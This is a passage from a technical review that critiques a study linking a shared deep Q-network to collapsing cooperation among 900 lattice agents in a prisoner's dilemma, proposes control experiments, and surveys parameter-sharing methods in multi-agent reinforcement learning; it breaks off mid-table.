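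Weng and Lee's gap can't confirm this because it is an absolute value, so it doesn't show which move had the higher value. Ku and colleagues, who gave each lattice player its own table, kept the sign. For each state, they subtracted the value of defecting from the value of cooperating, averaged the difference over players, and counted the players for whom it was positive. With three or four neighbours, the average was negative in every state, but some players still valued cooperating more, and their number rose when more of their neighbours had cooperated. The same figures for the 32 states of the shared network would show whether it still makes cooperation depend on what the neighbours do.

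Even a shrinking signed gap would describe the fall in cooperation more than explain it, because under softmax the gaps in the states that agents meet determine how often they cooperate.

### Is the network too small?

Weng and Lee write that the shared network has to fit incompatible signals within a fixed capacity, which it eventually exceeds. This is unlikely, because the network has 770 weights and only 64 Q-values to store. Since all four neighbours matter equally to the payoff, an agent could do well with just 20 values, one pair for each combination of its own last move and the number of cooperating neighbours.

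A hidden layer of this kind can reproduce any table of 64 values exactly. Multiplying the five digits by 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 and adding the results gives each state its own number from 0 to 31. A network with 31 rectified linear units can then produce a line that bends at the whole numbers and passes through any 32 chosen values. The second output can use the same units with different weights. Weng and Lee's network has 96 units, about three times as many as it needs. Training may still fail to find the right weights, because an update for one state also shifts the values of others.

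The sweep over hidden-layer sizes supports this. Larger networks produced more cooperation when exploration was weak, but at high B, cooperation ended at similarly low levels for every network size. If capacity had been the limit, cooperation should have persisted at higher values of B with larger networks. Weng and Lee say in the appendix that extra capacity does not prevent the collapse, which is hard to reconcile with their discussion.

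The decline also appeared under every setting tested in the other sweeps, although at low B, Huber loss gave more cooperation than squared error and AdamW gave more than Adam. This is good evidence that the decline doesn't depend on one unlucky setting, but it doesn't show that sharing is the cause, because every population in the sweeps had a shared network. A decline caused by the game, the exploration schedule or Q-learning itself would also have appeared under all these settings.

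The tests on larger lattices come closer to testing pooling. When 2,500 agents instead of 900 fed one network, cooperation was slightly lower at low B but otherwise fell along nearly the same curve. If each extra agent added conflict, the larger population should have stopped cooperating at a lower B. This is only weak evidence against pooling as the cause, because the harm might already have reached its maximum with 900 agents.

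### What pooling adds when the agents are alike

According to Weng and Lee, the conflicting signals come from agents that face different local contexts and are at different stages of learning. But agents that fully share a network cannot be at different stages, because there is only one learner, and all 900 agents use its current weights and the same temperature. They also have the same payoffs and the same number of neighbours. At the start of training, only their random moves distinguish them.

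Agents that share a network can still push its values in opposite directions. If future rewards are ignored and the network values cooperation at 0.9 in some state, an agent that cooperates with four cooperators earns 1 and pushes the value up, while a cooperator with one defecting neighbour earns 0.6875 and pushes it down. But an agent with its own network would also meet both outcomes, at different times, and average them in the same way. On a lattice where every position is equivalent, the average over many agents should match one agent's average over many steps, so pooling reduces noise without adding conflict, as long as the policy stays the same and no agent is stuck in unusual surroundings.

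Pooling matters when agents' surroundings differ in lasting ways that the inputs don't reveal. For example, some agents might have neighbours who would retaliate against a defection, reducing the defector's future reward by 0.5, while the others have neighbours who would not react. If defecting brings an immediate gain of 0.25, it leaves an agent in the first group 0.25 worse off overall and one in the second 0.25 better off. If the groups are equally large and see the same inputs, a shared network learns that defecting and cooperating are equally good. Agents with separate networks could learn the better move for their own surroundings, but only if those surroundings stayed the same for long enough.

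This is probably the best case for Weng and Lee's mechanism, and it even produces the vanishing gap. It also produces a prediction that they do not discuss. At high temperatures, everyone's moves are close to random, so agents' surroundings change quickly and differ little on average. Conflict from pooling should then be weakest during the hottest part of training, which is when their account needs it to be strongest. Lasting differences might still develop later, as the temperature falls. They are not far-fetched on a lattice. Ku and colleagues compared their simulations with a calculation that ignores spatial structure, and with two to four neighbours the two differed most, because neighbouring players' strategies were correlated. (Ku and colleagues studied separate tables, so this shows only that local differences can arise, not that pooling them does harm.)

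Weng and Lee do not report measuring this kind of conflict, but it can be measured directly by comparing the agents' gradients, the directions in which each agent's data would move the weights. *HyperMARL* (2024) does this with cosine similarity, which is 1 when two gradients point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposed. In shared networks for cooperative team tasks, *GradPS* finds "futile neurons", whose updates cancel out because the agents' gradients conflict. This impairs learning, and the paper proposes making several clones of each such neuron as a remedy.

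*Single or Multiple Policies for Phase-Structured Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) tests whether the many phases of a task interfere with one another when they share one policy. Fewer than 2% of phases had a gradient that pointed against the shared update, so the test rejected destructive interference. The phases did dilute one another's updates. As the number of phases M grew, the gradients of single phases aligned less well with the shared update, but only about as fast as 1/√M. This is the expected rate if the gradients are equally long and orthogonal, because their average is then 1/√M times as long as each gradient and has a cosine similarity of 1/√M with each.

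On the lattice, a low similarity between each agent's gradient and the shared update would not by itself show that agents were undoing one another's learning. With 900 unrelated gradients of equal length, the similarity would be only 1/30. A useful test would count how many agents' gradients point against the shared update at each level of B. It would also need a baseline, such as the conflict among one agent's own gradients at different steps, because random rewards alone produce some opposing updates.

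### Exploration without a neural network

Exploration can also remove cooperation when there is no hidden layer to blur features. In the small table that Bertrand and colleagues studied, no run achieved cooperation at an exploration rate of 0.2. This suggests that blurred features are not a necessary cause, but because both players used the same table, it does not show whether pooling contributes.

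*Learned Collusion* (2023) also removes the sharing by giving its two Q-learners separate tables. Each learner compares its own values for cooperating and defecting. More experimentation helps them escape from mutual defection, but it also makes cooperation harder to sustain. The pair goes through "disorganized phases", in which each player's two Q-values stay high but nearly equal. Such a phase can last long enough for the values to drop, after which the players are stuck defecting for a long time. This resembles Weng and Lee's finding of ordinary-sized Q-values with almost no gap between them, so that pattern does not require a shared network.

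These examples don't explain why Weng and Lee's populations that had explored more during training still cooperated less when all populations were evaluated at the same temperature. An example in *Bifurcation Mechanism Design* (2017) shows that past temperatures can have a lasting effect on softmax learners even without a neural network. Two players start near one of the two stable outcomes of a game. One player's temperature rises slowly until only one resting point remains, then returns to its original value. The players end up at a different equilibrium from the one where they began, an effect known as hysteresis.

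*Dynamics of Boltzmann Q-Learning in Two-Player Two-Action Games* (2011) analyses learning between two players without memory. In some games, learning has three resting points below a critical exploration rate and one above it. The one-round prisoner's dilemma has a single resting point at every exploration rate, so hysteresis cannot occur there. But players who remember the last round have several equilibria, some cooperative and some not. On the lattice, the population might therefore reach a different equilibrium after a hot start than after a cool one. This is a conjecture, since neither work covers 900 agents with memory. An experimenter could test it by taking a population that already cooperates, raising the temperature and lowering it again, once with a shared network and once with separate tables.

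Ku and colleagues' study of neighbourhood size shows another way cooperation can fall without a shared representation. A player with 12 neighbours had a table of only 26 values, yet it typically cooperated for one step at a time and switched moves in 14% of steps. A player with one neighbour switched in about 2% of steps, and its few cooperative moves came only from exploration.

Ku and colleagues call the behaviour with 12 neighbours near-random, which is too strong. If cooperation comes in single steps and players switch 14% of the time, they cooperate in about 7% of steps, while a player who tossed coins would switch half the time. Their explanation, that the network has too little experience of rare states, remains plausible, but it probably doesn't account for the fall on Weng and Lee's lattice. Agents there always had four neighbours, and strong exploration should give the network more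 experience of rare states.

### The effect of adding inputs

Weng and Lee's best evidence is an experiment in which they changed what the network could see. They kept the learning algorithm, payoffs and lattice the same and added the current temperature, a coarse indicator of training progress, or both to the five inputs:

| Added input | Effect on cooperation as B rises |
|---|---|
| None | Falls steadily |
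| Temperature | Slightly higher than without it at low and intermediate B, then falls below it |
| Training progress | Much higher within a narrow intermediate range, then falls sharply |
| Both | Stable, with a slight increase |

This is a strong reply to several of the objections above. With both inputs added, cooperation no longer declined under the high-B schedules, even though they were just as hot and left just as little time for learning at low temperatures. Strong exploration therefore does not make cooperation impossible to learn in this game. Any explanation that relies only on the payoffs, on weak reciprocity at high temperatures or on a lack of time must also account for this result, which supports Weng and Lee's claim that something about the inputs matters.

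It is less clear whether the missing information causes the fall. The temperature falls linearly over training, so within any one run, a progress indicator adds no information for a network that already receives the temperature. Yet adding the temperature alone made cooperation worse at high B, while adding both inputs kept it stable. This difference must come from how the network learns from its inputs, for example from their scale or the extra weights attached to them. A control with an uninformative extra input, such as a constant or random noise, would show how much of the improvement comes from such side effects.

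The usual reason for adding such inputs also hardly applies here. Foerster and colleagues, who proposed them in 2017, observed that an agent's Q-values would stop shifting if its network took the other agents' policies as input. Policies that are themselves deep networks are far too large for this, but an agent only has to tell apart the policies that produced the data in its replay buffer. A small "fingerprint", such as the training iteration and the exploration rate, is enough. On the lattice, the shared buffer holds only the last 100 steps. If the temperature falls from 1.0 to 0.1 over training, it changes by less than 0.001 over those steps, so the fingerprints in the buffer are almost identical.

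The added inputs may also help the network partly correct for lag in its Q-values, which trail the population's behaviour because the weights change slowly and the target network can be up to 2,000 steps old. A network that receives the temperature can learn a trend, such as cooperation becoming more valuable as the temperature falls. In Weng and Lee's example, four cooperating neighbours mean one thing early in training and another later. The problem would then be outdated values in the weights instead of old transitions in the buffer, and a separate learner could have it too.

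Weng and Lee also describe the experiment inconsistently in their discussion. They write that the added inputs delay the collapse at all levels of exploration, although temperature alone reduced cooperation at high B. They also write that the collapse persists at high exploration despite these inputs, although cooperation with both inputs was stable or slightly rising. The second statement supports their claim that better inputs cannot overcome a limit built into sharing, but the reported curve does not.

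Changing agents' inputs can greatly change how much they cooperate, even when they share no weights. Son and colleagues trained agents separately and let them choose their own partners. In some runs, the network also received the partner's identity as a five-digit binary code. When agents could see only the partner's last move, adding the identity significantly reduced mutual cooperation, to below 30% of interactions. When they could see the last five or ten moves, mutual cooperation with the identity was above 50%, and the difference was no longer significant. Son and colleagues suggest that defectors used the codes to find unconditional cooperators and avoid partners who would retaliate.

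The added-input experiment shows that the original five inputs were part of the problem, but it cannot show that sharing was, because every network in it was shared. The missing comparison would train 900 agents with separate networks on the same schedules, with and without the temperature and the progress indicator. If cooperation fell without these inputs and recovered with them, as it did in the shared population, sharing would not be needed to explain either result. If separate learners kept cooperating at high B without the extra inputs, Weng and Lee would have strong evidence that pooling caused the fall. Repeating both conditions with tables of 64 values in place of the networks would then show whether the hidden layer contributed to the fall.

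## Ten networks of ninety agents

In almost all of Weng and Lee's populations, all agents shared a single deep Q-network. In the exception, they divided the 900 lattice agents into ten groups of 90 and gave each group its own network, with the same architecture and learning procedure. They compared the two designs by their collapse thresholds, which depend on the criterion chosen for cooperation. With one network, the threshold fell steadily as the exploration strength B rose. With ten, it fell similarly at first, then levelled off and partly recovered at high B.

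Weng and Lee conclude that smaller sharing groups reduce the damage from exploration, and their abstract states that grouping "consistently alleviates collapse". Their case against sharing depends heavily on this experiment, the only one in which they split a population between networks. The result is weaker than it sounds, because the grouped populations cooperated much less to begin with, and the criterion was therefore only 0.15 for the ten networks, compared with 0.55 for the single one.

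### Fewer games against copies

Weng and Lee assigned agents to groups at random, regardless of position. Sorting them by similarity, as some designers of team tasks do, would serve no purpose here because all 900 agents have the same task. Each agent shares its network with 89 of the 899 others, so the chance that a given neighbour uses the same network is about 10%. Roughly two thirds of the agents have no neighbour on their own network. With a single network, every opponent uses the same network. Grouping therefore changed both how many agents contribute experience to each network and how often agents play against others on their own network.

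The second change could greatly affect cooperation. When the two players in Bertrand and colleagues' game shared one table, they switched from defecting to cooperating in the same round, and the reward for mutual cooperation then kept them cooperating. Suppose everyone on the lattice defects at a dilemma strength of 0.25. If all the agents share one network and it switches to cooperation, every agent's payoff rises from 0 to 1. If only one of ten networks switches, its agents meet a cooperator in about 10% of their games and a defector in the rest, so their average payoff falls from 0 to 0.099 − 0.25 × 0.901, or about −0.13. If everyone is cooperating and only one of the ten networks switches to defection, its agents' average payoff rises from 1 to about 1.13.

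Let w be the chance that a neighbour uses the same network, and D the dilemma strength. A network gains by switching alone to cooperation if w − (1 − w)D > 0, or equivalently D < w/(1 − w). Above that value, it gains by switching alone to defection. For ten random groups, the boundary is 89/810, or 0.11. Weng and Lee tested dilemma strengths from 0.10 to 0.40, so in nearly the whole range a network did better by defecting against the other nine. When all agents share one network, they gain by switching together to cooperation at any dilemma strength.

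Q-learning compares the two moves of one agent at a time and does not make this calculation, which also assumes that each network always cooperates or always defects, whatever its input. But the reward that follows a joint switch determines what the network learns next, as it did in the two-player game. The loss of coordinated switching is therefore a plausible reason for the grouped populations' low cooperation, which Weng and Lee do not explain.

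The tests on larger lattices fit this idea. Cooperation hardly changed when 2,500 agents instead of 900 supplied data to one network, with every agent still playing only against copies of itself. When each network learned from 90 agents and nine games in ten were against other networks, cooperation was much lower. This suggests that an agent's opponents matter more than the number of agents contributing data. The comparison is rough, though, because the number of agents per network changed less than threefold in the first case and tenfold in the second.

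### Two criteria for one comparison

Weng and Lee chose the two criteria so that cooperation would cross each one within the tested range. They argue that using different criteria does not affect the comparison, because they compare how the thresholds change with B, not how high they are. That is a fair defence of a claim about trends, but it does not support the claim that grouping produces more cooperation.

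The evidence on the level of cooperation points the other way. The need for separate criteria suggests that at 0.55 the grouped populations would have failed across much of the range, perhaps even in the mildest dilemma. At 0.15, the shared population might have passed nearly everywhere, and its "collapse" would have largely disappeared. The two criteria are so far apart that Ku and colleagues' lattice players, who cooperated roughly 29% of the time with three neighbours, would count as a collapse at 0.55 and as sustained cooperation at 0.15.

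A population can also pass the lower criterion, 0.15, while preferring defection in every state and defecting in 85% of its moves. At the evaluation temperature of 0.10, a population whose values are the same in every state scores 0.15 if it values defection about 0.17 more than cooperation. It reaches the higher criterion, 0.55, if it values cooperation about 0.02 more than defection. An indifferent population would score 0.50.

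### How worse learning could look like recovery

The recovery at high B might not involve any cooperation in the ordinary sense. A population that had learned only the payoffs of a single round would value defection more than cooperation by exactly D in every state. It would have no reciprocity, but softmax would still make it cooperate in some of its moves during evaluation, and its cooperation would drop below 0.15 only at a dilemma strength of 0.17. By Weng and Lee's measure, its collapse threshold would therefore be in the middle of the tested range.

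Now suppose that the network has learned only part of defection's advantage:

| Share of the advantage learned | Cooperation at D = 0.10 | Cooperation at D = 0.25 | Cooperation at D = 0.40 | D at which cooperation reaches 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 27% | 8% | 2% | 0.17 |
| 75% | 32% | 13% | 5% | 0.23 |
| 50% | 38% | 22% | 12% | 0.35 |
| 25% | 44% | 35% | 27% | 0.69 |

The threshold rises as learning gets worse. This can't happen with the criterion of 0.55, because a population that prefers defection in every state never reaches 0.55, no matter how little of defection's advantage it has learned.

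Weng and Lee found that the gap between the two Q-values in the shared network shrank almost to zero as B rose. If the gap also shrank in the grouped networks, both populations would have moved towards 50% cooperation, the shared one from above and the grouped ones from below. The shared threshold would fall and the grouped threshold would rise, so a single process would account for both trends. The grouped networks' recovery would then be a drift towards random play.

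This leads to the opposite of Weng and Lee's reading, namely that smaller groups learn to defect more reliably. A network that mostly plays against other networks gets a clearer record of what defection earns, because its opponents do not all change strategy when it does. On this reading, its low cooperation is a sign that it has learned its short-term interest well. As exploration increases, it first removes whatever reciprocity the groups had, which lowers the threshold, and then interferes with learning to defect, which raises the threshold again.

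The published results are not enough to choose between these readings, because Weng and Lee report the gap only for the shared network. The signed gaps of the ten grouped networks would help. If cooperation really recovers at high B, some networks should assign cooperation a higher value when their neighbours have just cooperated. If the networks are only moving towards assigning cooperation and defection equal values, the gaps should shrink in every state.

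Greedy evaluation would be an easier check, because the recovery would disappear if the networks still assigned a slightly higher value to defection than to cooperation in every state. Weng and Lee describe such a test only for the shared network.

### What an average of 15% can hide

Each point on the threshold curves depends on an average over 30 runs, and very different sets of runs can have the same average. If three of the 30 runs ended at 90% cooperation and the other 27 at 7.6%, the average would be just under 16%, enough to pass the grouped criterion. The average would be the same if one network out of ten were cooperative in every run. A few unusual runs could therefore move the grouped threshold, whereas it would take about 18 such runs to pass the shared criterion of 0.55.

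Such split outcomes do occur in simpler games. *Evolution of cooperation with Q-learning: the impact of information perception* (2024) follows two players, each with its own Q-table, from 16 combinations of starting tables. Mutual cooperation was the only stable outcome at a dilemma strength of 0.1, and mutual defection was the only one at 0.4. At 0.2 and 0.3, both were stable, and the starting tables determined which one the players reached. Weng and Lee tested the same range, from 0.1 to 0.4.

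Other studies, including Bertrand and colleagues', avoid the problem by counting runs. For each payoff setting, *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* reports how many of 1,000 simulations had both players defecting in more than half the rounds. For the lattice, a plot of all 30 runs, with each run's ten networks shown separately, would show whether all the groups cooperate a little or a few of them cooperate a lot.

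### Data, updates and the age of the buffer

Grouping changed the training as well as which agents shared a network. Each of the ten networks received a tenth as much experience as the single network. If each drew one batch of 256 transitions per step, as an identical learning procedure would imply, the ten networks together made ten times as many updates. Each transition was then sampled 2.8 times on average, compared with 0.28 times under full sharing. The grouped networks fitted a smaller sample much more closely, which could affect how accurately they learned the value of defection.

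The age of the data may also differ. Weng and Lee do not specify whether each group had a full-sized replay buffer, which would span 1,000 steps instead of 100, or an equal share of the 90,000 places, which would still span 100 steps but hold only 9,000 transitions. They write that everything else was the same in both designs, which fits either arrangement. The code would show which they used, but they say only that it is on "the author's GitHub" and give no link.

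Older data probably does not explain why the grouped populations cooperated so little. In the shared population, larger buffers, which hold older data, raised cooperation when exploration was weak. On a schedule from 1.0 to 0.1, the temperature falls by less than 0.01 over 1,000 steps, so old transitions come from nearly the same level of exploration as new ones. Older data could still have a different effect when ten networks adapt to one another, because it may come from games against networks that have since changed strategy.

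### Separating the network from the data

An earlier experiment on team tasks shows how to separate shared weights from shared experience. *Shared Experience Actor-Critic for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) compares three designs: agents with their own networks and only their own experience, agents with one network trained on everyone's experience, and agents with their own networks that each train on everyone's experience. In the third design, a weight corrects for the fact that another agent's policy produced the data. Over five runs, the average final returns included:

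| Task | Separate networks, own experience | One network, pooled experience | Separate networks, pooled experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three predators catching a prey | −0.04 | −0.04 | 1.93 |
| Foraging on a large grid, three agents | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.43 |
| Small warehouse, four robots | 40.1 | 36.8 | 45.1 |
| Large warehouse, four robots | 13.8 | 9.5 | 24.0 |

Pooling experience helped only when the agents kept separate weights. In the warehouses, the single shared network did worst. The proposed explanation is that identical policies stop agents from developing different behaviours that would help them coordinate. Agents that learned entirely alone improved at different rates, so a robot that learned early made all the deliveries and left the others with little to learn from.

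These results don't predict what would happen on the lattice. The method assumes that one agent's experience teaches the others something useful, and the lattice agents have no separate roles to learn. The gains were also smaller when the experimenters tried the same idea with deep Q-learning. But the design would fill the two empty places in Weng and Lee's comparison:

| | Each network learns from 90 agents | Each network learns from all 900 agents |
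|---|---|---|
| One network chooses all moves | Not tested | Shared design |
| Ten networks choose the moves of 90 agents each | Grouped design | Not tested |

An experiment to fill the top-left place would have all 900 agents act through one network but store only the transitions of 90 randomly chosen agents in its buffer. Bertrand and colleagues did this on a small scale when they updated the shared table with only the first player's experience. The network would then have the same amount and age of data as a grouped one but would still play only against copies of itself. If cooperation stayed as high as in the shared design, a lack of data could not explain the grouped populations' low cooperation.

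In the bottom-right design, ten networks would all train on one common buffer. Deep Q-learning can use another agent's one-step transitions without correction. Weng and Lee's five-step returns are less suitable, because four of the five rewards depend on moves that a different network may have chosen. An experimenter could use one-step targets in all four designs, but learning would be slower. If ten networks with a common buffer cooperated as much as a single network, shared experience would matter more than shared weights.

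### Varying the size of the sharing group

Two group sizes cannot show how cooperation depends on the amount of sharing. A full experiment would range from 900 separate networks to a single one, and it would use both random groups and compact groups of adjacent agents. Ten rectangles of 6 by 15 agents, for instance, cover the lattice exactly, and 88% of neighbouring pairs then share a network. The other compact groups in this table are 3-by-3 squares and bands that run right around the lattice:

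| Agents per network | Networks | Neighbours on the same network, random groups | Neighbours on the same network, compact groups | Dilemma strength below which a joint switch to cooperation pays, random groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 0% | 0% | None |
| 9 | 100 | 0.9% | 67% | 0.01 |
| 90 | 10 | 9.9% | 88% | 0.11 |
| 180 | 5 | 20% | 92% | 0.25 |
| 450 | 2 | 50% | 97% | 1.00 |
| 900 | 1 | 100% | 100% | Any |

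If Weng and Lee are right that pooling more agents' experience harms cooperation, cooperation at high B should improve as the groups get smaller, whether random or compact. If playing against copies supports cooperation, compact groups of 90, but not random ones, should behave much like the single network. In that case, cooperation among random groups should change most between about 80 and 260 agents per network, where the boundary in the last column falls within the tested range of dilemma strengths.

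Members of compact groups also have more similar surroundings, so their experience may conflict less. Results at low B would help to separate this effect from the advantage of playing against copies, because conflict from exploration should be weak there while the advantage should remain.

To give every network the same amount of training data, the experimenter could run as many parallel copies of the lattice as there are networks. Ten networks would each control 90 agents in each of ten copies, and 900 networks would each control one agent in each of 900 copies. Every network would then receive 900 new transitions per step, and a buffer of 90,000 transitions would cover 100 steps. With one batch per step, every network would also get the same number of updates. Because the networks are so small, the largest version needs roughly 2 × 10¹⁴ arithmetic operations per run, which is modest for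 a current graphics processor.

The missing design with 900 separate networks is practical. In *Enhancing Cooperation through Selective Interaction and Long-term Experiences in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Ren and Zeng (2024) trained 900 agents on a lattice that shared no parameters. Each agent had two networks, one for choosing between cooperation and defection and one for choosing which neighbours to play. Training took 60,000 steps, with ten copies of the environment in parallel and five runs per setting.

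Cooperation reached nearly 99% in their population when the payoff for exploiting a cooperator was 1.20, against 1 for mutual cooperation, and fell to 29% when it was 1.26. These figures cannot replace the missing comparison, because the agents could refuse to play with defectors, they remembered four rounds, and being exploited was no worse for them than mutual defection. Their learning signal also included how well the other move had done across the population. But a threshold experiment should test dilemma strengths that are close together, since a change of 0.06 can turn almost full cooperation into mostly defection.

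Son and colleagues' 32 agents also had separate networks, and their results give a rough idea of what to expect without partner choice. On graphs with a few highly connected agents and an average path longer than three steps, mutual defection never exceeded 60% of interactions. At least one player therefore cooperated in at least 40% of interactions, which means at least 20% of all moves were cooperative. Separate deep Q-learners can thus pass Weng and Lee's grouped criterion at a dilemma strength of 0.25, although these agents moved at random only 5% of the time and so explored much less than the lattice agents did at high B.

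All the designs need to be judged by the same criterion. Full curves of cooperation against B, measured under both greedy and the usual evaluation, would be better than thresholds. A useful baseline is the level of cooperation that softmax alone produces in a population that has learned only the one-round payoffs. Thirty runs may also be too few when outcomes split between high and low cooperation. If half the runs ended at 90% and half at 7.6%, the standard error of the average would be about 7.5 percentage points, so moderate differences between group sizes could easily be due to chance.

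Finally, the experimenter should repeat the whole series with tables in place of the networks, to test whether the hidden layer contributes. Ku and colleagues used separate tables and Bertrand and colleagues used a shared one, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to compare. For example, Ku and colleagues started their values between 0 and 1, well below the 10 that lasting mutual cooperation was worth, whereas Bertrand and colleagues deliberately started theirs high. The tables in the new series should therefore have the same starting values and softmax schedules as the networks.

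## Sharing among similar agents, and inputs that tell agents apart

Weng and Lee grouped their lattice agents at random. Designers of other systems usually share a network among agents that are similar in some way, such as having the same job. Another option is to use one network for all agents and add an input that identifies which agent it is acting for. Both designs fall between full sharing and full separation.

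Most of the evidence on network sharing and inputs that tell agents apart comes from team tasks, or from tasks where agents have their own rewards but little reason to exploit each other. This evidence shows when sharing helps agents learn, but not whether it makes them cooperate in a social dilemma.

### One network for each kind of agent

Christianos and colleagues introduced selective parameter sharing, which groups the agents before they start learning. The agents first act at random while the program records their observations, actions and rewards. An encoder network then turns each agent's ID number into a code of five values, and a decoder network uses this code with the agent's observation and action to predict the reward and the next observation.

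The encoder's only input is the agent's number, so the code can carry information only about that agent, such as what earns it a reward. Agents with the same abilities and goals therefore get similar codes. K-means, a standard clustering method, groups the codes, and each group of agents trains its own shared network.

In one test, coloured particles had to move to the landmark of their own colour, but no particle could see its own colour. A single shared network treats a red particle and a blue one alike if they see the same thing, so at best it can send them all to a spot that is not too far from any landmark. The encoder can still distinguish the particles, because moving towards the red landmark brings reward to some of them and not to others.

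In another test, robots in a warehouse earned 1 for each delivery of a requested shelf of the right colour, and nothing for anything else. A delivery takes a long sequence of correct moves, so a robot learning alone may hardly ever see a reward. The table gives the best total return in each task:

| Task | Separate networks | One network per group | One shared network | Shared network with identifier |
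|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 particles, 3 colours | −190 | −180 | −612 | −221 |
| 30 particles, 5 equal groups | −401 | −372 | −1,438 | −547 |
| 30 particles, 5 unequal groups | −388 | −379 | −1,339 | −722 |
| 4 robots, 2 colours | 2.93 | 7.03 | 0.57 | 2.42 |
| 8 robots, 2 colours | 0.28 | 20.88 | 0.55 | 10.35 |
| 16 robots, 2 colours | 0.33 | 32.27 | 1.03 | 21.30 |

Full sharing failed with both the particles and the warehouse robots. Separate networks did well with the particles, which get constant feedback on their distance from the landmark, but almost completely failed with eight or more robots. Grouping did well with both. Its lead over separate networks in the particle tasks is mostly within the variation between runs, so the warehouse is better evidence for grouping. There, all the robots of one colour could learn from one robot's rare success.

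Christianos and colleagues also tested whether the shared network with identifiers was too small. They used ten particles with one to eight colours, and gave the network about 18,000 more weights for each extra colour. It still did not learn the tasks with several colours. They conclude that the agents' updates interfered with one another, which fits the result better than a lack of capacity.

The number of groups matters mainly if it is too low. With nine robots in three colours, extra groups made little difference, but too few lowered the returns. (The paper describes the extreme case of one group as equivalent to separate learning. It is equivalent to full sharing.)

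This method would not separate the agents in most of the dilemmas covered so far. The players in a symmetric prisoner's dilemma have the same moves and payoffs, so the encoder would give them similar codes and they would end up in one group. Seven identical agents in Clean Up would also be grouped together, even if the best outcome has some of them cleaning and the others harvesting. Christianos and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest that clustering agents again after some training might reveal roles that do not show in random behaviour.

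### Shared and separate Q-learning in team tasks

Papoudakis, Schäfer and colleagues (2020) ran a larger comparison, with more tasks and with Q-learning included, in *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks*. They trained nine algorithms on 25 tasks, with and without sharing, using five runs each. All agents in a task received the same reward. The shared networks always received an agent identifier, so the benchmark has no results for full sharing without one.

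Averaged over algorithms, sharing raised returns in every family of tasks except the matrix games, in which two players repeatedly choose from three actions. The averages do not differ significantly, but some individual results do. For independent Q-learning, the closest of the nine to the methods in the dilemma studies, the best returns include:

| Task | Shared network with identifier | Separate networks |
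|---|---|---|
| StarCraft, three units against five | 21.15 | 11.80 |
| Foraging, 10 by 10 grid, three agents | 0.93 | 0.54 |
| Foraging, 15 by 15 grid, four agents, three food items | 0.54 | 0.16 |
| Tiny warehouse, four robots | 0.72 | 0.44 |
| Climbing game (a matrix game) | 195 | 150 |

Sharing helped most when rewards were moderately rare. In the warehouse, Q-learning agents learned almost nothing with either shared or separate networks, while the best policy-gradient method with a shared network scored 49.

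The exception comes from the penalty game, and it matters because the matrix games most resemble a prisoner's dilemma. In the penalty game, both players earn 10 if one chooses the first action and the other the third, 2 if both choose the middle one, and a penalty if both choose the first or both the third. Over 25 rounds, the best total is 250 and the safe total is 50. With a penalty of −25, the reported averages and spreads are consistent with seven of 45 runs reaching 250 with separate networks and none with a shared network. A few lucky runs therefore explain most of the exception. In the climbing game, sharing did slightly better on average, as it did for Q-learning.

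In both games, the best outcome requires the two players to choose different actions. Every algorithm reached about 250 in the penalty game when the penalty was zero, so a shared network with identifiers can learn to do this. With a penalty, however, no shared network did. Sharing may make it harder to find outcomes that require players to act differently. The games contain no temptation to defect, so they do not test cooperation in a dilemma.

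### Newer methods draw the line inside the network

Since 2021, researchers have moved away from fixed groups. In *Adaptive Parameter Sharing for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Lou and colleagues (2023) assign each type of agent to a different region of one shared network, so the types behave differently without additional trainable weights.

Hu, Pu and colleagues (2025), in *Heterogeneity in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, keep separate groups but revise them during training. They measure how differently two agents respond to the same inputs, or how differently the environment responds to the two agents. At regular intervals, the program clusters the agents by these distances and matches the new groups to the old ones to decide which network each new group gets. The designer does not have to choose the number of groups. With the same settings throughout, the method matched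 or beat seven alternatives in all the tasks tested. Where they varied the interval, changing it from 20 to 2,000 updates hardly affected the results.

In StarCraft battles with identical units, Hu and colleagues found that the agents still came to differ through their interactions and divided up the work. Their method handles such differences, which random behaviour before training cannot reveal. Training was slower, at 71% of the speed of full sharing, compared with 95% for separate networks. The number of distances between agents also grows with the square of the population, reaching 404,550 for 900 agents.

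*Prism* (Kim, Oh and Kim, 2026) goes further and gives each agent its own version of a single network. It writes each weight matrix as a sum of patterns, each with a strength (a singular value decomposition). All agents share the patterns, but each agent can weaken or switch off some of them. For a layer with 64 inputs and 64 outputs, this means storing at most 64 additional numbers per agent, whereas masking each weight separately would take 4,096.

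Kim and colleagues also compared simpler designs. On StarCraft and foraging tasks, where agents do best by acting alike, they used QMIX, which combines the agents' Q-values into one value for the team, and full sharing did better than separate networks. On simulated robots in which different agents control different limbs, they used an actor-critic method, and separate networks did better. Grouping agents before training, as Christianos and colleagues do, underperformed on the first set of tasks and gave mixed results on the second. Kim and colleagues attribute this to its reliance on early data. Their own method was competitive on both sets.

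The newer results support the original finding that sharing works best for agents that should behave alike, but they weaken the case for sorting agents only once, at the start. None of these experiments used a social dilemma. *Prism* adds a training term that rewards agents for using different patterns. In a dilemma where everyone should cooperate, this term might push some agents towards defection, so designers would need to test it before relying on it.

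### Why identical observations are a problem

Agents that share a network and receive the same input have the same Q-values, so they can act differently by chance but cannot reliably take different roles.

*HyperMARL* illustrates this with a game for two players and two actions. Each player earns 1 if their actions differ and 0.5 if they match. Suppose both use the first action with probability α. Their actions differ with probability 2α(1 − α), so the average payoff is

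0.5 + α(1 − α) = 0.75 − (α − 0.5)².

The shared policy does best by choosing between the two actions with equal probability, which earns 0.75 on average. A greedy shared Q-network without random tie-breaking does worse, because both players always take the same action and earn 0.5. If the network also receives an agent identifier, it can learn that player 1 takes the first action and player 2 the second, so both earn 1.

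Terry and colleagues prove more generally that attaching a different label to each agent's observations lets one function reproduce any set of individual policies, including the best policy for each agent, because no two agents ever have the same input. They describe this as proving convergence to optimal policies, but the proof shows only that a suitable policy exists, not that training will find it.

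The experiments in *HyperMARL* show how large that gap can be. In a repeated version of the game, each agent sees everyone's last actions. With n agents and n actions, an agent earns 1 for a unique action and 1/k if k agents choose the same one. A second game rewards agents for all choosing the same action. The agents learned with a simple policy-gradient method, over ten runs:

| Game | Agents | Separate networks | Shared network | Shared network with identifier |
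|---|---|---|---|---|
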